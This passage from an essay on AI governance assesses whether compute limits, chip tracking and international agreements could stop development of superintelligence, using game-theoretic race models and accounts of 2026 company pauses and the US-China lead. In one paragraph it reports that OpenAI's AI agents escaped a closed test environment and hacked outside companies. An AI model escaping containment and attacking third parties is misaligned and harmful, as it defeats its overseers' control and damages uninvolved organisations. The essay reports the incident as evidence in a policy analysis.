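Barnett's regime would lower the threshold as methods improve, and a law could set a schedule for this or leave the number to an agency. But the regulator would still have to cover more people every year, as Hanson argues, and the threshold can't be lowered forever. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Going from 16 data-centre chips to one would take two and a half years if the compute requirement fell 3-fold a year, and eight months if it fell 60-fold a year. Lowering the threshold therefore works for a limited time, and prolonging it would require restrictions on research. Those restrictions would extend control from hardware to ideas, which is the kind of expansion Hanson predicts.

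A stronger reply is that cheaper training is no use to someone who cannot get the chips. The few factories that make advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. New ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature, so Barnett thinks a cheap alternative to these factories is unlikely in the near term. A regulator that tracks chips from a few factories doesn't need to decide which software counts as AI or inspect every company that writes it. This advantage lasts only while useful training requires large amounts of specialised hardware. It also depends on governments keeping the supply chain narrow, which is one purpose of export controls on chipmaking equipment.

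Another reply is that only the most capable systems need control, and few people can build those. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs: an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from the same budget. Whoever spends the most therefore stays ahead and usually reaches dangerous capabilities first. The leaders' budgets have also grown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has risen about fivefold a year, so it has become more expensive to stay at the frontier, even as the price of matching last year's frontier has fallen.

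*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured both trends in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, and the compute used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. Premise 2 therefore describes the spread of older AI well, but is a poor guide to who can build the next generation.

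Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". Their reasoning assumes that the leaders keep advancing, and they note that a ceiling on performance lets smaller developers catch up. They were thinking of tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where little improvement is left to make, but a legal ceiling would have the same effect. Hanson's objection to regulating only the top systems is therefore a strong one against a ban. Licensing that let the leaders advance under supervision would keep the group at the top small, whereas a ban would let others catch up, and the regulator would have to watch a growing number of people capable of exceeding the limit.

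How close those people would be to superintelligence depends on where the ceiling is set. Barnett and Scher want it well below the danger level, which would leave followers further to go with better methods alone. If it were set just short of superintelligence, followers would have almost no distance left to cover.

### Training across many sites

A developer can also get around a limit on the size of clusters by spreading one training run over several of them. This used to be impractical because chips training a model together had to exchange results after every step, which requires very fast links inside one building. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally combine its changes with those of the other sites.

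*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a distributed training method that was used to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional distributed training and matched the quality of a model trained at a single site. The sites could use different generations of chips, and a failure at one did not stop the others.

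Twelve billion weights is far fewer than a frontier model has, so the result does not show that anyone could train a frontier model this way in secret. Who owns the sites also matters. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish a run distributed across several large clusters from a decentralised one that pools contributions from a community. For large companies, the main obstacle to distributing a run is inconvenience. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a run drawing 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Inspectors could find sites of that size fairly easily. Many small clusters joined over the ordinary internet would be harder to regulate, and Epoch AI treats them separately in *How far can decentralized training over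 the internet scale?* (2025).

Spreading a training run across many small clusters does not reduce the total compute it needs. Training Grok 4 in a year on clusters of 16 H100-class chips would take 2,500 clusters, or 40,000 chips, even if dividing the run lost no efficiency. Someone would have to acquire all of those chips and coordinate them without being noticed. But algorithmic progress also makes this easier. If it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, about 1,500 chips would be enough after three years. If the factor were 6, fewer than 200 would be enough.

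Barnett suggests several countermeasures, including a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a tighter limit on their size, and searches by internet providers or intelligence agencies for the traffic that distributed training produces. He concedes that competent opponents might disguise this traffic and that tighter limits would make inspection more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could become less able to detect frontier training runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites a critic, Mueller, whose position is close to Hanson's. Mueller argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. That conclusion would follow if any computers could be used for training. But as long as a large run still needs tens of thousands of specialised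 chips, a government can concentrate on those.

### Smuggled and stockpiled chips

Concentrated chip production helps a government only if it knows where the chips go. Smugglers already move AI chips past American export controls into China. Barnett warns that governments may also make chips harder to track, since a state that expects a ban could stockpile them beforehand, and one that holds them in secret military data centres may refuse to let anyone count them.

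A thousand untracked H100-class chips are a tiny share of the world's supply and far too few to repeat Grok 4's training in a year with the original amount of compute. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, they would be enough after a little over two years, provided that someone could gather them or link them efficiently. An amount of smuggling too small to threaten a treaty when it was signed might therefore defeat it later, even if no further chips went missing.

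## Why one developer or state may not stop alone

Untracked chips threaten a ban only if their owners want to train with them. Premise 3 is about why they might. If rivals will overtake any developer or government that stops, even one that fears superintelligence has a reason to keep building. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post, disputes a blunt version of this argument, which it quotes as "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Anthropic has used a milder version to explain why it exists. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

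Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning holds.

### Two players who can stop or build

Suppose two players, who may be companies or states, each decide once whether to stop or build. A player who builds superintelligence alone gains V, and a player who stops while the rival builds loses L. A catastrophe would do damage D to both of them, whoever caused it. Its probability is p if one player builds and q if both do, with q higher because players in a race take less care. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. One player's payoffs are then:

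| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player stops** | 0 | −L − pD |
| **Player builds** | V − pD | (V − L)/2 − qD |

Now let V and L both be 10 and D be 100. These numbers and the probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| What one player gets | p = 5%, q = 8% | p = 20%, q = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Player builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Player stops alone | −15 | −30 |
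| Both build | −8 | −25 |

At the lower risk, a player does better by building, whether the rival stops (5 rather than 0) or builds (−8 rather than −15). Both therefore build and get −8, although both would have got 0 by stopping together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Premise 3 is strongest here, because even after both players promise to stop, each still gains by cheating.

At the higher risk, a player whose rival builds still does better by building, since −25 is better than −30. But if the rival stops, the player now does better by stopping too, because building alone brings −10. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop only if it trusts the other to stop. Once both have stopped, neither gains by starting again. With these numbers, a player should stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is more than one in three.

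More generally, stopping is the best reply to a rival who stops whenever pD is greater than V, which here means a risk above 10%. It is also the best reply to a rival who builds whenever (q − p)D is greater than (V + L)/2, which here means that joining the race would add more than 10 percentage points to the risk. If p were 20% and q were 35%, for example, a player would get −30 by stopping alone and −35 by joining the race.

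Premise 3 therefore depends on how dangerous the players think superintelligence is, and they may disagree. Suppose one side believes the lower pair of probabilities and the other believes the higher pair. The unworried side builds whatever the other does, and the worried side, expecting this, builds too. Persuading one government of the danger is not enough if its main rival remains unconvinced.

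When both players are companies in the same country, their government can change the payoffs. At the lower risk, a penalty that reduced a company's payoff from building by more than 7 would make stopping its best choice whatever its rival did, and both companies would be better off than in the race. Within one country, premise 3 is therefore an argument for regulation. Karpf (2026) makes the same point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulations shape market incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. States have no government above them, so they would need an agreement that each had its own reasons to keep.

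### Racing by cutting corners

The game above treats the risk as fixed, but a developer in a race can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of that choice. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

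In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε/n to the risk that it wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk altogether for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because cutting corners then does less to help a team win.

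Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. When two teams with maximum enmity and µ = 1 learn how capable they are, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. An inspection regime that told rivals how close they were might therefore increase the danger, though the result does not apply to inspections that confirm nobody is building at all. Extra competitors usually increase the danger too. They can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner of a larger field is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

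The model cannot show that stopping is futile, because no team in it can stop. Even a team that chooses complete safety still builds, only more slowly. The model also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by giving up speed. People who think nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence would dispute that. In the model, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and none would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues present the model as a simplification. They recommend building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. These steps would make losing the race matter less or reduce the number of competitors.

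### Whether fear can stop a race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the state wins, and pausing carries none. They base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, in multiples of the benefit of winning safely.

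If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once C exceeds about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, a state should pause even while its rival races. Doubling their measure of uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing easier to justify, because it lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

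Unequal rivals behave differently. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, it should pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if the other state races, because the leader would probably be the one to cause the catastrophe. The laggard has more to gain from a sprint and keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader stops and the laggard tries to overtake it, as premise 3 predicts, but the leader is still acting in its own interest.

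The model makes pausing look better than it would be under a real ban, because a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. Such a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to prevention. Roussel and colleagues also treat the contest as a single decision by two players, and expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. They argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls and the founding of government safety institutes since 2023. This is reasonable evidence about the direction of opinion, but it doesn't show whether Washington or Beijing is near a threshold.

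Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan models a race already under way, in which players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. A catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser alike, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. On this account, even smaller disasters that served as warnings would not deter anyone.

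The simple game shows what this result depends on. When the rival builds, joining in improves a player's payoff by

(V + L)/2 − (q − p)D

If joining adds nothing to the risk, q equals p and D drops out of the calculation, so the player builds no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. If joining adds to the risk, a large enough D makes stopping the better choice. Anthropic goes further than Tan in its calculated bet, where it assumes that a careful developer's presence makes the outcome safer, so that q is lower than p. In that case, a larger D gives the developer a stronger reason to build. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety also induces others to race towards superintelligence, which would raise the risk the bet was meant to reduce.

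The result also depends on when the players choose. Tan contrasts it with that of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. By Tan's account, they found that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of getting there first. Their players choose before a race begins, whereas Tan's assume that the opponent is accelerating. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also concludes that adding existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

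In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that usually motivate a race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a race risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, and that cooperation is the sound strategy.

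The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because all these models allow a race when the players think the danger is small compared with the prize. Tan adds that a race can also continue when each player is sure the other will not stop. That certainty may itself keep the race going. In an assurance game, a government that accepts premise 3 builds because it expects its rival to build, which gives the rival a reason to build too. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize. Both remedies would change the payoffs, so even Tan thinks policy could affect the race.

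### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's change of policy

AI companies have already had to decide whether to hold back while their competitors carried on. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including leading AI researchers. Companies did not pause and went on to invest heavily in larger training runs.

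Premise 3 predicts that outcome, but so do other explanations. The letter was only a request, and some developers rejected it for reasons unrelated to rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said his company was not training GPT-5 at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he was sceptical at the time because he thought developers could not have used the extra time well. He compares alignment research on the models of 2023, which aimed to make them act reliably on human intentions, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He gave this explanation three years later, and he runs a company that profits from building AI. But if he and others saw no use for a pause, their refusal is weak evidence that competition would have prevented one.

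Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is clearer evidence. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped that pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, the new version requires the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead. Anthropic's duty to wait now ends when a competitor catches up, which in effect makes premise 3 part of its rules. This shows how seriously the company takes the premise, but it could be wrong about its rivals.

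In June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A critic at the blog Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival never would. The offer would be sincere in an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could safely make it, knowing that nobody would take it up.

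Employees have made a similar case. By the end of July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government. They say that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They seek support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the expected acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language.

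The signatories and the people who call regulation futile both accept premise 3, but they disagree about premise 4, on whether anyone can check and enforce an agreement. The signatories conclude that governments should act, while the others conclude that governments can't. The employees' testimony is some evidence of competitive pressure, since they work under it, but it also gives their employers an excuse not to act first.

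### What companies held back in 2026

The letter appeared soon after an incident that made OpenAI pause some of its work. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. In August OpenAI said it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

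These decisions are some evidence against Tan's claim that warnings will not deter anyone. A leading developer interrupted its work during a race, after a failure that had caused little lasting damage. But the interruptions were brief. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 but released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the halt.

Anthropic's best-known delay came in November, when it postponed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said it would wait longer if its progress on safety was not satisfactory by then. Headlines called this a pause, but the company had not stopped a training run. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic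 pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and used the time to protect its weights against theft. It also held back the general release of some advanced models. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, and the company had released two new models on 9 November.

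*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits and that developers can make it safe. He adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The remark shows how much his position depends on his estimate of the danger. It is also hard to reconcile with premise 3 in its strict form, because a company that would stop on its own judgement must believe that stopping alone can sometimes be right.

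Outsiders cannot confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pre-training begins. The company had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying a training run for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

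It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In October he wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back another model, Mythos, from February to June. Investors did not seem worried by the delay, and the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced in November. But an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so nobody can say how much of the rise was a response to the delay. Investors might have reacted quite differently to a full stop. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes one scenario in which Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day.

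Competitive pressure is clearest in the gap between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require of everyone. The company will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop a more capable one. Amodei's proposed law would require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic may have other reasons for starting with a short trial, but the comparison suggests that a developer acting alone restrains itself much less than it would if its competitors had to wait too.

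Restraint by one company can also influence others, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In September Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators access like that of an employee, and OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of this. This is an example of a rival following instead of taking advantage, although letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping. Meanwhile other developers kept releasing models. Google's Gemini Neon was very well received in November, and one user whom Zvi quotes said it had met a standard that no other model could, including Anthropic's. Nothing links that success to the delays at Anthropic or OpenAI.

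OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed by weeks or months and remained among the leaders, which refutes the claim that competition leaves companies no room for restraint. But neither stopped developing more capable AI, and a company could repeat all these measures and still build superintelligence slightly later. Neither company waited long enough for a rival to overtake it decisively, which is what would happen to a developer that stopped for good, according to premise 3. How long a developer can hold back alone seems to depend on its lead, as Anthropic's revised policy acknowledges. That lead is short among American companies, but Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

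## Whether China would overtake the United States during a slowdown

American politicians treat that gap as a reason not to slow down at all. In September 2026, after Amodei and other company heads had called for a slower pace, Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," because the country would then "lose our edge to China". He also said that companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). These positions are hard to reconcile, because China would gain as much ground if all the leading American companies chose to slow down for six months as it would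 if Congress imposed an equivalent slowdown.

"There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reported the remark and took it as aimed at Americans who oppose new data centres near their homes. Bessent does not object to every constraint on AI companies, however. A week later he told a House committee that developers should be liable for what they build, without exemption, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

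David Sacks made the most explicit prediction. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that if the United States paused all development, the Chinese "will race ahead," adding, "It's pretty clear they're not going to stop." When he said "every month counts," he was assuming a US lead of six to nine months.

The claim combines two predictions: that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed while American ones slowed, and that the American lead is too short to last if this happened. Some measures would also reduce the lead more than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the main proposals for safety rules have fairly cheap requirements, such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure. Johnson's warning on CNN is therefore a weaker argument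 against regulation in general than against a moratorium.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one index, then works out how long ago American models reached the level of the best Chinese ones. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Other recent estimates are close to this average. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models only on cyber tasks and found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. This suggests that the gap has narrowed in an area that governments worry about.

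Some reports make the lead look much smaller because they measure scores instead of time. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cited a Stanford University report that found a 2.7% difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in July, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. These percentages do not show how long it would take to close the gap. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both released in December 2025, scored 152.0 and 144.6, a difference of only 5%. Yet Chinese developers have typically needed months to make up differences that look small on such scales.

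A gap measured in months can mean two things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position). Epoch AI measures the backward-looking gap. Predicting what would happen during a slowdown requires the forward-looking gap, and estimating it requires assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI will speed up research.

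Published models also give an incomplete picture. A detailed analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026 adds about two months to Epoch AI's figure, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while some evidence suggests that Chinese companies rush theirs out.

### Why compute alone implies a longer lead

The ChinaTalk analysis estimates how far behind Chinese developers would be without American work to learn from. Its main estimate, about 13 months, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think-tank in Washington. It is based on how capability has risen with compute in the past and on the compute advantage of leading American developers, who have roughly 16 times as much as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.

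Epoch AI measures a gap of about half those 13 months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates shortens Chinese developers' lag by about 6.5 months. IFP based this estimate on the limited evidence available, including DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.

These numbers imply a rule for converting compute into time. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute advantage R, then

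lead in months = 13 × ln(R) / ln(16)

and each doubling of R adds 3.25 months. Distillation's 6.5 months would then be worth two doublings, or four times as many chips. That is the same comparison that 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on careers and global problems, makes when describing IFP's estimate.

ChinaTalk suggests that 6.5 months is probably too low, because Chinese developers benefit from American work in other ways too. It calls all of these "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. A company a few months behind can adopt methods that others have shown to work. It can also buy the training data and practice environments that American companies paid a premium for, often for far less a few months later. Researchers read each other's blog posts, and spies may steal secrets or model weights.

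The compute estimate could be wrong in several ways. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the American advantage at about fivefold and expected China to be only three to six months behind, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. Chinese companies might also use compute more efficiently. The ChinaTalk author doubts that efficiency explains much, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements, and because Chinese innovations also spread to American companies. IFP's figure for distillation is especially uncertain, since other estimates are mostly similar but vary a good deal.

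### What different slowdowns would do to the lead

A slower frontier would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, which is the main reason to doubt that they would carry on at the same speed. The ChinaTalk analysis covers two kinds of slowdown: limits on what developers can use, such as compute or AI that automates research, and longer delays before they release new models.

Its author expects limits on inputs to cost the United States a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each further gain in capability requires a multiple of the previous compute, so a developer that gives up half of its compute loses much less than half of its capability. The formula above gives a rough idea of the effect, assuming that Chinese compute stays the same and that copying always closes half of the gap:

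| Compute that American developers keep | American advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

Even a cut of three-quarters would leave some lead. But the lead would shrink further if American compute stayed capped while Chinese compute grew. If Chinese compute doubled every year, a 16-fold lead would disappear in four years. The table also leaves out limits on automated research, which have no obvious equivalent in chips.

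Release delays look better for the United States. Suppose learning from American models is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for new models to learn from. The balance between the two countries might barely change, and the author thinks the gap might even widen if unreleased models are counted. However, release delays would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, so they would do little by themselves to prevent superintelligence. American companies would lose some revenue, though the author argues the money would not necessarily go to their Chinese rivals.

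The author concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own, without an agreement with China. That conclusion applies better to a limited slowdown than to preventing superintelligence. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers could keep copying them until they reached the American level, after perhaps seven months. To go further, they would have to rely on their own resources, which IFP estimates put them about 13 months behind. They might therefore pull ahead about a year after the Americans stopped. This is a rough inference from uncertain figures, and models that automate research could shorten that time. But it supports Johnson and Sacks on one point, which is that the United States would eventually lose its lead under a permanent American ban unless China also stopped or could not go further alone.

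Events in November 2026 gave some evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on American resources. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if a new American rule cut off all the computing power it rents abroad. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation would have the quicker effect, on updates to existing models, while losing overseas compute would mainly affect the large training runs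 behind new flagship models.

According to IFP figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, the formula implies that the US lead from compute alone would grow by a little under three months. This is less than the delay Moonshot fears, but Moonshot rents its compute and prefers overseas suppliers, so it has more to lose than larger companies with stockpiles of chips.

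This evidence is preliminary. The accounts of delays at Z.ai and Moonshot come from unnamed people, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, in the same month and claims that a new design lets the model match others about three to four times its size. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA also interviewed, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

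Chinese developers may also find ways around the barriers to distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to adapt. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign intermediaries. Hiding a model's reasoning does less to protect its coding skills, because customers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a rival can train on both. Chinese developers seem to have copied most and come closest to the frontier in coding, which also matters for automating AI research.

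### Whether any lead would be large enough

Some supporters of pacing want the United States to widen its lead first and slow down afterwards. Zilan Qian, of the research organisation GovAI, argues in another ChinaTalk article from December 2026 that the time to slow down may never come. People in Washington told her that stricter controls on chips and distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough. She infers from existing policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

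Qian calls the arguments that sustain this anxiety the "but China" bundle. They treat China's strengths in other areas as signs that it will soon catch up at the frontier. She disputes several of them:

- **Talent.** Well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of compute leaves researchers less freedom to experiment. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
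- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and China's big platforms do not share their data with each other. Companies in both countries therefore train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Developers also increasingly rely on specialised data for the later stages of training. One projection has these stages taking 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. China's industry for producing such data is much less developed.

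Her evidence on talent is weaker than it looks because it follows people who had already moved to the United States by 2019. The Stanford report that Rogelberg covered found that the number of new experts moving to the United States was falling to a very low level, and 80,000 Hours says a growing share of the leading researchers who study in China stay there to work. Qian replies that even a real brain drain would be too slow to matter during a slowdown. Her point about electricity holds only while chips remain scarcer than power. If Chinese manufacturers made many more chips, even inefficient ones, cheap electricity would be a real advantage.

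American officials' statements support her broader claim, since Sacks and Trump drew the same conclusion from quite different estimates of the lead. Sacks thought the lead was too short for the country to give up any of it. Trump claimed in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and gave the size of the lead as a reason not to slow down, saying "we're going to keep it that way" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

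A defender of Amodei's position could answer that it does include a limit. Amodei says that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead and no more, so any extra month of lead could allow another month of caution. That answers Qian in principle, but the government would still have to be willing to give up the lead, and Trump and Sacks have both said that they would rather keep it.

### The strongest case for worrying

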